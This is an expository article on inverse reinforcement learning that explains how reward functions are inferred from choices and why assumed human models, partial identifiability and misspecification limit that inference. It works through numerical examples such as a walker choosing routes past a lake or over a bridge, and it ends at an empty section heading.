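# Inferring human preferences from choices: the limits of inverse reinforcement learning and the role of the assumed human model

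## How a utility function is inferred from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person, an animal or a machine wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is to find a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Computer scientists named the problem around 1998, but economists and psychologists had already been inferring preferences from choices for decades and had developed much of the mathematics.

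Engineers took an interest in inferring reward functions because they are hard to write down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats a robotics example in which it is unclear what reward to program into a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, though most people could show it how. More ambitiously, some AI safety researchers want machines to learn what people value by watching them, which requires the inferred reward function to represent those values accurately.

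Inferring what people want from what they do requires an assumption about how wants produce actions. A man who walks past the gym every evening may dislike exercise, or he may wish every evening that he had gone in, and his behaviour is the same either way. The assumed rule that connects a reward function to behaviour is the *human model* (some papers call it a behavioural model), and every method below contains one, including those that seem not to.

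### From revealed preference to random utility

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of the consumer on purchases, because economists can observe purchases but not utility. If a shopper buys A when she could have afforded B, she reveals that she prefers A to B. The theory requires only that she be consistent, meaning that she must not buy B instead on another day when she can afford A. Later economists proved that a shopper whose choices never contradict one another in this way, even through long chains of comparisons, behaves exactly as if she were maximising some utility function. That function only ranks her options, so it shows that she prefers A to B but not by how much.

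Real shoppers take A on Monday and B on Tuesday from the same shelf at the same prices. The psychologist Duncan Luce dealt with this in 1959 by treating choices as probabilities. He assumed that the ratio between the chance of taking A and the chance of taking B does not depend on what else is on offer. It follows that each option has a positive weight, and that the chance of choosing an option is its weight divided by the total weight of the menu. With each weight written as the exponential of a utility u, this becomes

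P(A) = exp(u(A)) / [the sum of exp(u(x)) over every option x on the menu]

The assumption is strong. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half, and then a blue bus identical to the red one except in colour becomes available. Luce's formula now predicts that she will choose each option a third of the time, even though the colour of a bus gives her no reason to drive less.

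In 1973 the economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula from different assumptions. In his *random utility* model, people always choose the option with the highest utility. The utility of A is u(A) + ε(A), where ε(A) is a shock that the person knows but the observer does not. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), the probability that A has the highest utility is exactly Luce's expression.

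Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof of this alongside a second derivation with no hidden shocks in it. Here the person chooses a set of probabilities q, and she maximises her average utility plus the entropy of q, a measure of how evenly she spreads her choices:

maximise Σ q(a)·u(a) + H(q), where H(q) = −Σ q(a)·log q(a)

Setting the derivative to zero gives log q(a) = u(a) + a constant, which is again Luce's formula. Kang extends this equivalence to choices made over time and notes that an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two accounts apart.

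The same model can predict a person's choices whether they vary because her preferences change or because she makes mistakes, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to help her. Suppose she chooses A over B 73 times in 100. If McFadden's account is right, she really did want B more on the other 27 occasions. If the variation is noise, as machine learning researchers usually assume, she made 27 mistakes that a good assistant would have corrected.

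The version in machine learning has one more number in it, the rationality parameter β:

P(A) = exp(β·u(A)) / [the sum of exp(β·u(x)) over every option x]

Researchers call this human model *Boltzmann rationality*, after the physicist whose formula for the energy of particles has the same shape, or simply noisy rationality. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows she comes closer and closer to always taking the best option. With only two options on the menu, dividing top and bottom by exp(β·u(A)) leaves

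P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(u(A) − u(B))))

With only two options, Boltzmann rationality is what statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons.

If a person picks A over B 73% of the time, the odds are 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1.0. So β·(u(A) − u(B)) is about 1.0. The same 73% is therefore consistent with a utility difference of about 1.0 if β = 1, or 0.5 if β = 2. An observer who thinks the person chooses carelessly must infer a strong preference, because random errors would have hidden a weak one, while an observer who thinks she chooses carefully must infer a weak preference.

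If β were the same for everybody on every occasion, its assumed value would only set the units of utility, like choosing feet or metres. But if β varies, assuming a single value can distort the inferred preferences. Suppose a person picks A over B 73% of the time when rested and C over D 73% of the time when in a hurry, and being in a hurry halves her β. Her preference for C over D is then twice as strong as her preference for A over B, but an analyst who uses a single β will infer that they are equal.

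### Choices that lead to further choices

Most actions matter for what they lead to, so a utility for each option on a menu is not enough. The usual framework is the *Markov decision process*. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by these parts:

- a set of states s (the situations the person can be in) and a set of actions a
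- a transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s
- a distribution over starting states
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), the number that says how good that step is for the person
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now

A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. It describes everything the person would do, including in states that she seldom reaches. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward she can expect from there on, with each later step counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. For single actions the useful quantity is Q(s, a), the expected total from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible for ever after:

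Q(s, a) = the expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′) available in the next state]

An optimal policy takes, in every state, an action with the highest Q.

The definition includes the discount factor γ because the best choice can depend on it. For example, a woman can stop at a café for a reward of 1 at the first step, or walk on to a better bakery for nothing at the first step and 2 at the second. The bakery is worth 1.8 if γ = 0.9, so she should walk on, but only 0.8 if γ = 0.4, so she should stop at the café. Her reward function is the same in both cases, so an observer who sees her stop at the café and wrongly assumes that γ = 0.9 will underestimate how much she values the bakery relative to the café.

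Boltzmann rationality still applies with Q in place of u, so the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)). With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, Q is 0.8 higher for the bakery, so she goes there about 69% of the time.

### The inverse problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem of using a record of an agent's behaviour and a model of its surroundings to find the reward function it is optimising, in the extended abstract *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its standard mathematical form and the first algorithms for solving it. The observed agent, the *demonstrator*, behaves optimally in a Markov decision process whose reward function is unknown, and the task is to infer that function. Ng and Russell named two uses for this, learning a skill from an expert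 and finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

Ng and Russell also worked out the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. The set is large and always includes some useless members. The simplest, as Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is a constant reward, which makes every behaviour optimal and so fits whatever the demonstrator did. To choose from the set, Ng and Russell preferred a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible, which a computer can find efficiently by linear programming. They offered this as a heuristic, and it is a sensible one for learning a skill. But there is little reason to think it identifies what a person wants, since people do not arrange their wants to make their choices clear-cut.

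Assuming optimal behaviour causes a second difficulty. If the café and the bakery differ at all in value, an optimal demonstrator never goes to the worse one, so one visit there rules out every reward function that ranks them correctly. Rawat and Rust describe the same problem in econometrics: people in the same observed situation make different choices, and a rule that permits only one choice per situation cannot explain this. Later methods therefore assign probabilities to choices.

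### Turning choices into an estimate

The data are a list of states and the actions that the demonstrator took in them, (s₁, a₁) up to (sₙ, aₙ). Kang stresses what the list lacks: there is no column for reward. What an analyst can compute is the *likelihood*, the probability of the recorded actions if some candidate reward function R were the true one:

P(data | R) = π_R(a₁ | s₁) × π_R(a₂ | s₂) × … × π_R(aₙ | sₙ)

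The human model enters at π_R, and nowhere else. This is the policy that a person with reward function R would follow, and some rule has to produce it from R. (The probabilities of moving from state to state belong in the product too, but they are the same for every R and drop out of the comparison.) If the rule is Boltzmann rationality, the logarithm of the likelihood is

log P(data | R) = the sum over i of [β·Q_R(sᵢ, aᵢ) − log Σ exp(β·Q_R(sᵢ, b))]

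where the inner sum runs over all the actions b open to her in state sᵢ. The formula rewards a candidate R for giving a high Q to the actions she took and a low Q to those she passed over. With another rule in the place of π_R, the same list of actions yields another estimate.

Two families of methods use this likelihood, or a close relative of it.

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced *maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, which builds on a result from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Suppose that a driver's reward is a weighted sum of features of her route, such as minutes, tolls and left turns, with unknown weights w. Then any policy that produces the same average features as hers earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still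 uses this matching condition to frame the problem. But many policies satisfy the condition, and so do many sets of weights. The maximum-entropy method picks out one answer.

1. Average the features over the routes that the driver took.
2. Consider every probability distribution over possible routes that has those same averages, and take the one with the highest entropy, which is to say the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the averages.
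3. Where actions have certain outcomes, that distribution always has the same form: the probability of a route is proportional to exp(w · the features of the route).
4. Find w by trial and correction. Guess the weights, compute the average features that the guess predicts, and compare them with the driver's. If she pays fewer tolls than predicted, lower the weight on tolls. Repeat until the averages agree.

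The gap between observed and predicted averages in the last step is also the slope of the log-likelihood, so the procedure finds the weights that make her routes most probable.

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the probability of a driver choosing a route rises exponentially with the route's total reward. If one route's total reward is one unit higher than another's, the driver is e (about 2.7) times as likely to take it. This is Luce's formula with whole routes as the options. A driver who takes the motorway out of habit does not choose this way, so the method will treat her habit as a preference for motorways.

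Where actions have uncertain outcomes, Ziebart's later work replaces this with *causal entropy*. In Skalse and Abate's formulation, the demonstrator maximises expected discounted reward plus α times the entropy of her policy at every step. Her action probabilities again have the Boltzmann form, with 1/α in the role of β, but they depend on a "soft" Q, which uses a smooth average over next actions where the ordinary Q uses the best one. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes makes mistakes but values each action as if she will make no more, whereas the soft Q accounts for the spread of her later choices. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several connections. A perfect traveller would take the faster route, but one who knows she might miss a connection may well prefer the direct train. The entropy term roughly captures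 this kind of caution.

Bayesian inference, which Ramachandran and Amir brought to the problem in 2007, keeps the likelihood and drops the search for a single best answer. The analyst begins with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function before seeing any data, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(R | data) is proportional to P(data | R) × P(R)

For each candidate, the computer solves the decision process to get Q_R, calculates the likelihood of the recorded actions, and multiplies it by the prior. There are too many candidates to evaluate them all, so in practice a program samples them, visiting the more probable ones more often, and uses the samples to approximate the whole distribution.

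The two-option example can be worked through with just two hypotheses, that u(A) − u(B) is 1 and that it is 0, with equal prior odds and β = 1. After 73 choices of A in 100, the odds are about 59,000 to 1 in favour of a difference of 1. But if two reward functions imply the same policy under the human model, they give every possible dataset the same likelihood, so no amount of data changes the prior odds between them.

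### Three sources of error

An estimate can be wrong because there is too little data. This is ordinary statistical error, and collecting more data reduces it. With β = 1, 73 choices of A in 100 give a 95% interval for the utility difference of about 0.55 to 1.44. With 7,300 in 10,000, the interval narrows to about 0.95 to 1.04.

*Partial identifiability* is the ambiguity that remains even with unlimited data and a correct human model. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would look the same to an observer. In the example, adding 5 to both utilities changes no choice, so no number of choices can determine their absolute level. If β is also unknown, choices cannot determine the size of the difference between the utilities either. When decisions are made over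 time, still more reward functions fit the same behaviour. Potential shaping, for example, adds terms to the rewards that cancel out over successive steps. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling*, observe that behaviour alone does not determine the reward function, even up to a change of zero point and scale.

*Misspecification* is a difference between the assumed human model and the way the person actually chooses. Suppose A is always on the left, and 60% of the time the person takes whatever is on the left without looking. The rest of the time she chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, which leads her to take A 32.5% of the time. Overall, she takes A with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.73. An analyst who doesn't know about the habit infers that A's utility to her is 1.0 higher than B's, when it is actually about 0.73 lower. More data only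 make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. The analyst also can't detect the error from the fit, because with a single pair of options, some utility difference will reproduce any percentage.

Whether an error counts as partial identifiability or misspecification can depend on how the analyst handles it. Leaving β open makes the estimate partially identifiable, while fixing β at the wrong value makes it misspecified. Leaving β open has some merit because it at least shows the reader how wide the range of possible estimates is.

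Skalse and Abate expect the assumed human model always to be misspecified, except perhaps in very narrow domains. They remark that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. The field's standard human models (optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising), by contrast, can each be written in a line or two of algebra. The practical question is whether a nearly correct human model gives a nearly correct reward function.

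### Copying a person and knowing what she wants

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants a machine to copy an expert can train it to map states directly to actions, without a reward function, which engineers call behaviour cloning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this with inverse reinforcement learning, using an expert's example routes through a city. A reward function can still help the machine copy the expert, because it also covers streets the expert never drove on, but it need not be the expert's own. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but that its policy still performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by that function.

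*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives as one reason for inferring rewards that they allow a forecast of behaviour in a different environment. The habit example shows how such a forecast can fail. As long as A stays on the left, the analyst's prediction that the person takes A 73% of the time is perfect. If A moves to the right, the analyst still predicts 73%, but the person now takes A only when she looks and prefers it, which is 0.4 × 0.325, or 13% of the time.

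Even the perfect prediction is useless if the aim is to learn what she wants in order to act for her, because an assistant that relied on it would bring her A every day. Leike and colleagues raise the further problem that acting is often a clumsy way to communicate a wish. Saying that you would like coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making it at eight for several days while a machine watches.

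So testing whether a method predicts choices does not show whether it has found the preferences behind them. Testing that requires knowing the true reward function. In a proof, the mathematician assumes one and derives what an observer could conclude about it. In a simulation, the programmer writes one, builds an artificial person who pursues it with chosen biases, and compares the estimate with the original, but those biases are only as realistic as the programmer made them. In a laboratory, the experimenter can assign one by paying participants for points, and real people then supply the mistakes, provided that the points are what they care about. When people make choices in their own lives, researchers don't know the true reward function and can check only the predictions. For the person who always reached to the left, those predictions would have held until somebody moved A.

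## Proofs about perfect data when the human model is right

Suppose an analyst has watched a woman long enough to know her whole policy, including what she does in states she rarely reaches. Suppose he also has the right human model, with the correct β and γ. Then neither a shortage of data nor misspecification can mislead him. Mathematicians have worked out what he still cannot learn about her reward function, and when that matters.

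### Units and wants

Every behaviour is optimal under a constant reward, so watching a person in a second environment cannot rule out that they are indifferent to every outcome. Amin and Singh point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an algorithm guaranteed to recognise every indifferent person would misjudge anyone with real preferences who behaved the same way. They therefore require an algorithm to find the right reward function for everyone who has preferences, and let it give any answer for someone who has none.

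This difficulty comes from assuming optimal behaviour. A Boltzmann-rational person with a constant reward would take each action equally often, so an analyst who sees her take A 73% of the time knows she isn't indifferent.

Amin and Singh's term *representational unidentifiability* covers the constant reward and any change of scale that leaves optimal behaviour the same in every environment. In their setting each state has a reward, and adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change optimal behaviour. A person with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states acts exactly like a person with 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. *Experimental unidentifiability* is ambiguity between reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in those the analyst observed.

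Amin and Singh regard representational unidentifiability as superficial, and they are right if the goal is to predict one person's choices. But it matters when an assistant has to weigh one person's wishes against another's, because the comparison requires a common unit, which neither person's choices provide.

Experimental ambiguity is harder to dismiss. When rewards belong to steps from one state to another, it has two main sources.

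### Liking the lake or liking the path

A walker can get home by route A or route B, each with two legs. Route A gives her a reward of 0 on the first leg and 10 on the second, which runs past a lake. Route B gives her 5 and then 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, A is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and B is worth 5.

Potential shaping takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for stepping from s to s′. Let Φ be 10 at A's midpoint and 0 everywhere else. The reward for A's first leg becomes 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and the reward for its second becomes 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0. Under this new reward, she likes the path at the start of A and doesn't care about the lake.

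| Version | A pays | B pays | Values at γ = 0.9 | Values at γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 0, then 10 | 5, then 0 | A 9, B 5 | A 4, B 5 |
| Path | 9, then 0 | 5, then 0 | A 9, B 5 | A 9, B 5 |

At γ = 0.9, her choices can't distinguish the two versions, because under both an optimal walker takes A and a Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 takes A 98% of the time. At γ = 0.4, she should take B if she likes the lake and A if she likes the path.

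The same cancellation happens in any environment. Along a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, shaping adds

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every course of action open to her in a state therefore loses the same amount. Her choices depend only on the differences between courses of action, and those don't change. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 and proved that it preserves optimal policies for any transition probabilities, as long as γ stays the same.

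Shaping can therefore move a reward from a goal to a step toward it. The analyst may conclude that she likes something she only puts up with to get to the lake. He might never notice the mistake unless he plans for her with a different γ from the one she used, perhaps because she has told him she wishes she were more patient.

### Getting across or setting out

When outcomes depend on chance, different rewards can also lead to the same choices. Suppose a bridge gets the walker across half the time, and the safe way round is worth 6. She might get 10 for making it across and nothing if she has to turn back, or she might get 5 either way because she enjoys being on the bridge. Trying the bridge is worth 5 on average in both cases, so in both an optimal walker goes round, and a Boltzmann-rational one with β = 1 tries the bridge 27% of the time.

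Then engineers repair the bridge, and it holds 90% of the time. If she wants to get across, trying the bridge is now worth 9, and she should take it. If she only likes being on the bridge, trying it is still worth 5, and she should keep going round.

Skalse and Abate say that two reward functions differ by *S′-redistribution* under a transition function τ if they give the same expected reward for every state and action when the next state, S′, is drawn from τ. The reward for one outcome can go up as long as the reward for another comes down to balance it. If an outcome has probability zero, its reward can be anything. For example, if someone has only ever crossed sound bridges, her choices give no evidence about how much she would mind falling into the river.

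Many papers write the reward as R(s, a), without the next state, which removes the ambiguity from the algebra. This does no harm in a single fixed environment. But in the bridge example it means assuming that she gets 5 for setting out, whatever happens next. If she really wants to get across, the analyst has made a wrong assumption about her reward before looking at any data.

### How much freedom remains

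For a demonstrator who maximises reward plus α times entropy, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch found every reward function that fits a given policy. They proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, if she takes every action with some positive probability, these are exactly the functions of the form

R(s, a) = α·log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × [the expected V(s′) after action a in state s]

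The policy fixes the logarithm term. V can be any real-valued function of the state, and whichever V the analyst picks is the value function of the resulting reward. The two V terms are again potential shaping, with Φ = −V, averaged over the possible next states.

Counting unknowns and equations shows why the freedom is this large. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent equations, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so n numbers remain free. In a city with 10,000 junctions and four directions at each, perfect data give 30,000 equations for 40,000 rewards, which leaves 10,000 numbers free.

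Some of the reward functions that fit are strange. If V is zero everywhere, the reward for each action is α times the logarithm of its probability. With α = 1, the walker gets −0.02 for setting out on A, −4.02 for setting out on B, and nothing afterwards. So an analyst can explain any such policy, even a farsighted one, as the behaviour of someone whose future is worth the same wherever she goes. Cao and colleagues remark that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly assume the demonstrator is short-sighted in this way.

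Economists knew of the problem earlier. In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed, for random-utility models of choices over time, that the choice probabilities determine the utilities only once the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the hidden shocks, and the utility of one reference action in every state. Fixing one action's utility in each state supplies n numbers, exactly the shortfall in the count above.

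Setting those reference utilities to zero can change the advice, so it is more than a choice of units. In the walker's case, let the reference actions be taking B at the fork and walking on at either midpoint, each with a reward of 0. Her behaviour at γ = 0.9 then implies that the reward for setting out on A is 4. At γ = 0.4 the analyst values A at 4 and B at 0 and recommends A, but she should take B if the lake was what she liked.

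Skalse and Abate compare the standard human models by how much ambiguity about the reward function remains once the policy is known. Under either Boltzmann rationality or entropy maximisation, the policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and no further. The ambiguity is strictly greater under optimal behaviour.

To see why, suppose the walker has a third route, C, worth 2, in addition to A, worth 9, and B, worth 5. An optimal walker always takes A, so the analyst learns nothing about whether she prefers B or C. A Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 also takes A nearly always, but otherwise she takes B about 20 times as often as C. The analyst can therefore learn from her mistakes that she prefers B to C, provided she makes them according to the Boltzmann formula.

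Under the Boltzmann and entropy models, the analyst can use any reward function that fits the walker's behaviour to plan for her in the environment where he observed her. The functions that fit differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which never change which of two policies is better there. If the model instead assumes that she acts optimally, he can be sure of the best policy but not of how the others rank, except when there is only one state and two actions. If she always breaks ties in the same way, he may not even learn that two routes were equally good.

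### Using the reward function somewhere else

People who infer rewards usually want to use them under new conditions. For example, an assistant with more money or better information than the person it serves acts in a different environment from hers. To measure how badly an inferred reward function could do in a new environment, Skalse and Abate needed a distance between reward functions. Subtracting one function's rewards from the other's is a poor measure. Multiplying every reward by 100 can make this difference large without changing the behaviour the function leads to. The difference is small between a function whose rewards are all near zero and its exact negative, even though they lead to opposite behaviour.

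Their *STARC distance* (for standardised reward comparison) takes three steps:

1. Replace each reward function by a standard representative, the same one for all functions that differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. For the version of the distance that they mainly use, this is the representative with the smallest Euclidean length, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared rewards.
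2. Divide by that length, so that scale no longer counts. (A reward function under which all policies are equally good has length zero and stays as it is.)
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the results.

The distance lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. It can be 1 only if one standardised function is the negative of the other, which means that they rank all policies in opposite orders. The walker's fork has a single decision with two options, so the distance there is either 0 or 1 unless she is indifferent. The lake and path versions are at distance 0 when γ = 0.9 and at distance 1 when γ = 0.4.

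The distance also limits regret. Suppose the analyst switches from one policy to another that his reward function rates at least as high. Skalse and Abate prove that the person's loss, as a share of the gap between her best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. They also prove a matching lower bound, so whenever the distance is large, some such switch would make her lose a large share of that gap. Both constants depend on the environment.

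Four of their theorems, numbered 52 to 55, apply this to transfer. They assume finitely many states and actions, with every state within reach.

- *New transition probabilities.* Suppose S′-redistribution under the old transition function τ₁ never changes the behaviour that the human model predicts, and the new function τ₂ differs from τ₁ in at least one state. Then some pair of reward functions predicts identical behaviour under τ₁ but has different optimal policies under τ₂ (Theorem 52). And whatever behaviour the analyst observed, the reward functions that fit it include pairs whose STARC distance under τ₂ is 1, or as close to 1 as one likes (Theorem 53).
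- *A new discount factor.* Suppose potential shaping with the old γ₁ never changes the predicted behaviour, the new γ₂ is different, and the person's action makes some difference to what happens next in at least one state. Then the same two conclusions hold under γ₂ (Theorems 54 and 55).

Optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising behaviour all meet these conditions.

Even a slight change in γ is enough, because Φ can be arbitrarily large. When the analyst shapes the reward with γ₁ and plans with γ₂, the terms no longer cancel, and each step leaves a remainder of (γ₁ − γ₂) × Φ(s′). Take γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 0.89, and let Φ be −1,000 at A's midpoint. The reward is then −900 on A's first leg and 1,010 on its second. Route A is still worth 9 at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.89 it is worth −1.1, and B looks better.

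Chance works the same way. A bridge worth 1,000 if it holds and -990 if it doesn't has an expected value of 5 when it holds 50% of the time and 24.9 when it holds 51% of the time.

Hardly anyone would believe that a walker loses 900 by starting on a path and gains 1,010 by finishing it. If the analyst can assume that every reward lies between −20 and 20, then every reward function that fits her behaviour at γ = 0.9 also ranks A above B at γ = 0.89. The theorems rule out a guarantee based only on the data and the human model. They allow one that also uses a bound, a prior or other knowledge about what people want, and any confidence the analyst has about a new environment must come from such knowledge. Small rewards don't protect him against a large change in γ, though. The lake and path versions contain no reward larger than 10, but they imply different choices at γ = 0.4.

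### Watching her under different conditions

The examples also suggest a remedy, which is to observe the walker under more than one condition. An analyst who sees her with both γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.9 can tell the lake from the path, because (with β = 1) she takes B 73% of the time in one case and A 98% of the time in the other. Watching her again after the bridge is repaired shows whether she wants to get across or just likes being on it, because she tries it 95% of the time in the first case and 27% of the time in the second.

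Cao and colleagues turned this into a theorem about entropy-maximising demonstrators. Their formula expresses R in terms of the demonstrator's policy and the unknown state values. Two sets of conditions, with different discount factors or transition probabilities, therefore give two expressions for the same R, one with unknown values V₁ and the other with V₂. Setting these equal gives one linear equation for each state and action, or n × k equations in 2n unknowns. If the conditions differ enough for the equations to determine V₁ or V₂ up to a constant, they also determine the reward function up to a constant.

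*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test, which a computer can run, for whether two demonstrators differ enough to identify the reward function up to a constant. For each action a, the test places I − γ₁Tₐ for one demonstrator beside I − γ₂Tₐ for the other, where I is the identity matrix and each Tₐ is the matrix of transition probabilities in that demonstrator's own environment. It then stacks the blocks for all the actions. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1, which means that the equations determine everything except the constant.

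The walker's fork fails this test when only γ changes. Rolland and colleagues' condition then requires that the differences between the actions' transition matrices have rank n − 1. The fork has four states (the fork, two midpoints and home), so the rank should be 3, but her action matters at only one of them and the rank is 1. The analyst can work out from her choices at the two discount factors that A's reward is 5 lower than B's on the first leg and 10 higher on the second, but he can't work out the rewards of either by itself. A's rewards could be 0 and then 10, with B's 5 and then 0. Or A could start with a hard climb, for a reward of −5, followed by a reward of 10, with B's rewards both 0. If a friend offers her an evening in town worth 6, then at γ = 0.9 she should walk in the first case, where A is worth 9, and go to town in the second, where A is worth 4.

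Even when the rank is right, small errors in the estimates can produce large errors in the recovered reward. Suppose the analyst's estimate of the gap in value between A and B may be off by 0.1 at each discount factor. With γ at 0.9 and 0.4, he recovers the 10-point difference on the second leg to within 0.4. With γ at 0.9 and 0.85, the error can reach 4. Cao and colleagues warn about this sensitivity. It also arises when the transition probabilities are estimated, since a small error in a matrix can change its rank.

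With people, the bigger obstacle is getting the second set of observations. Nobody can set a person's discount factor. An analyst can look for two people who differ in patience, but the theorem applies only if they have the same reward function, and a patient person and an impatient one may well have different ones. Changes in the environment, such as a bridge reopening or a bus route closing, are easier to find. The analyst then has to assume that the person's tastes stayed the same and that she knew about the change, and he needs the transition probabilities before and after it.

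Amin and Singh let the analyst choose the environments. If the analyst can set any transition probabilities for a fixed set of states and actions, a small number of environments is enough to identify an optimal demonstrator's reward function up to shift and scale, and that number grows only logarithmically. If the analyst has to choose from a fixed list, a greedy procedure that always picks the most informative environment next does nearly as well as possible. One of their examples is a psychologist rearranging a maze for a mouse, but few people would let a researcher control their surroundings this way.

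Some preferences can't be inferred from choices, however many environments the analyst observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems with an *exogenous* variable, one whose next value depends only on its present value and not on what the person does. Weather is an example. Someone who loves sunshine gets more reward on sunny days whatever she chooses, so this reward adds the same amount to every policy and doesn't affect her decisions. Missing this preference matters only once she can change the weather she experiences, for instance by moving to Spain. Such variables are common in real decision problems, and Rolland and colleagues give customer demand and stock-market swings as examples.

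An analyst who already knows where the reward function will be used does not always need to identify it fully. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which any reward function that fits two demonstrators leads to an optimal policy in a particular third environment, even though many functions still fit.

### Assuming something about the reward function

Other remedies limit the reward functions that the analyst considers. If he assumes that rewards depend only on the state, a single environment may be enough to identify them. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if one action from some third state can lead to the first and another action can lead to the second. States joined by a chain of such links also count as linked. When each action has only one possible outcome, the reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. (With uncertain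 outcomes, the result also needs a rich enough set of actions.) A person's choice between two next states from the same state shows how she compares them, because the analyst has assumed that she doesn't care which action she takes to get there. That assumption fails for anybody who dislikes the drive but likes the beach, unless the analyst counts being in the car as a separate state.

A known deadline can also help. On the last step before it, she has no future to consider apart from any final reward, so her choices directly show differences in immediate reward. One step earlier, she has one future step to consider, and so on backwards. Cao and colleagues prove that her choices can identify the reward function up to a constant if the function stays the same throughout, the analyst knows the final reward, she can reach every state by the end, and her possible sequences of actions differ enough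 in how long they keep her in each state. The analyst must know how she behaves with each number of steps left, so he has to see the same countdown many times.

A third approach builds the reward from a short list of features with unknown weights, as in the example of tolls and left turns. Rolland and colleagues extend their rank test to this case, and the test is easier to pass with fewer features. Suppose the analyst decides that the walker can care about only two things, the lake on A's second leg and a view on B's first. Her choices at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.4 then give two equations, 0.9 × lake − view = 4 and 0.4 × lake − view = −1. Their only solution is lake = 10 and view = 5, so the fork is no longer ambiguous. But if B in fact has no view and A begins with that hard climb, her choices are exactly the same. The analyst then wrongly concludes that she likes views, and he can't tell from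 the data that his list left out the climb.

All of this assumes that what she wants does not change. If the reward function can vary between time steps, the analyst has n free numbers to choose at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, try two ways to narrow the choice for entropy-maximising demonstrators over a fixed period. One is a *sparsity* prior, which selects the explanation with the fewest changes in the reward function. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the period, fitting one reward function to as many steps as it can explain, then marking a change and starting again with a new function. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time.

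Their other prior is that the rewards have low *rank*, meaning that the rewards at all times are mixtures of a few features. The approach above assumes this too, but here the analyst doesn't have to name the features in advance. The algorithm looks for the smallest number of features that is sufficient. Minimising rank exactly is hard in general, so they solve an easier approximation.

Shehab and colleagues tested both priors in gridworlds, small artificial maps where a simulated agent moves from square to square. Their proof guarantees that the algorithm finds the simplest history that fits the data, which may not be the true one. If a woman changes her mind twice but a single change would also explain her actions, the algorithm returns a history with one change. The algorithm also needs the probability of every action in every state at every moment, or a good estimate of it. A programmer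 can get this by running a simulated agent through the same period thousands of times. A person goes through the period only once, so her behavior provides just one action in one state at each moment.

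## Proofs about people whose way of planning is unknown

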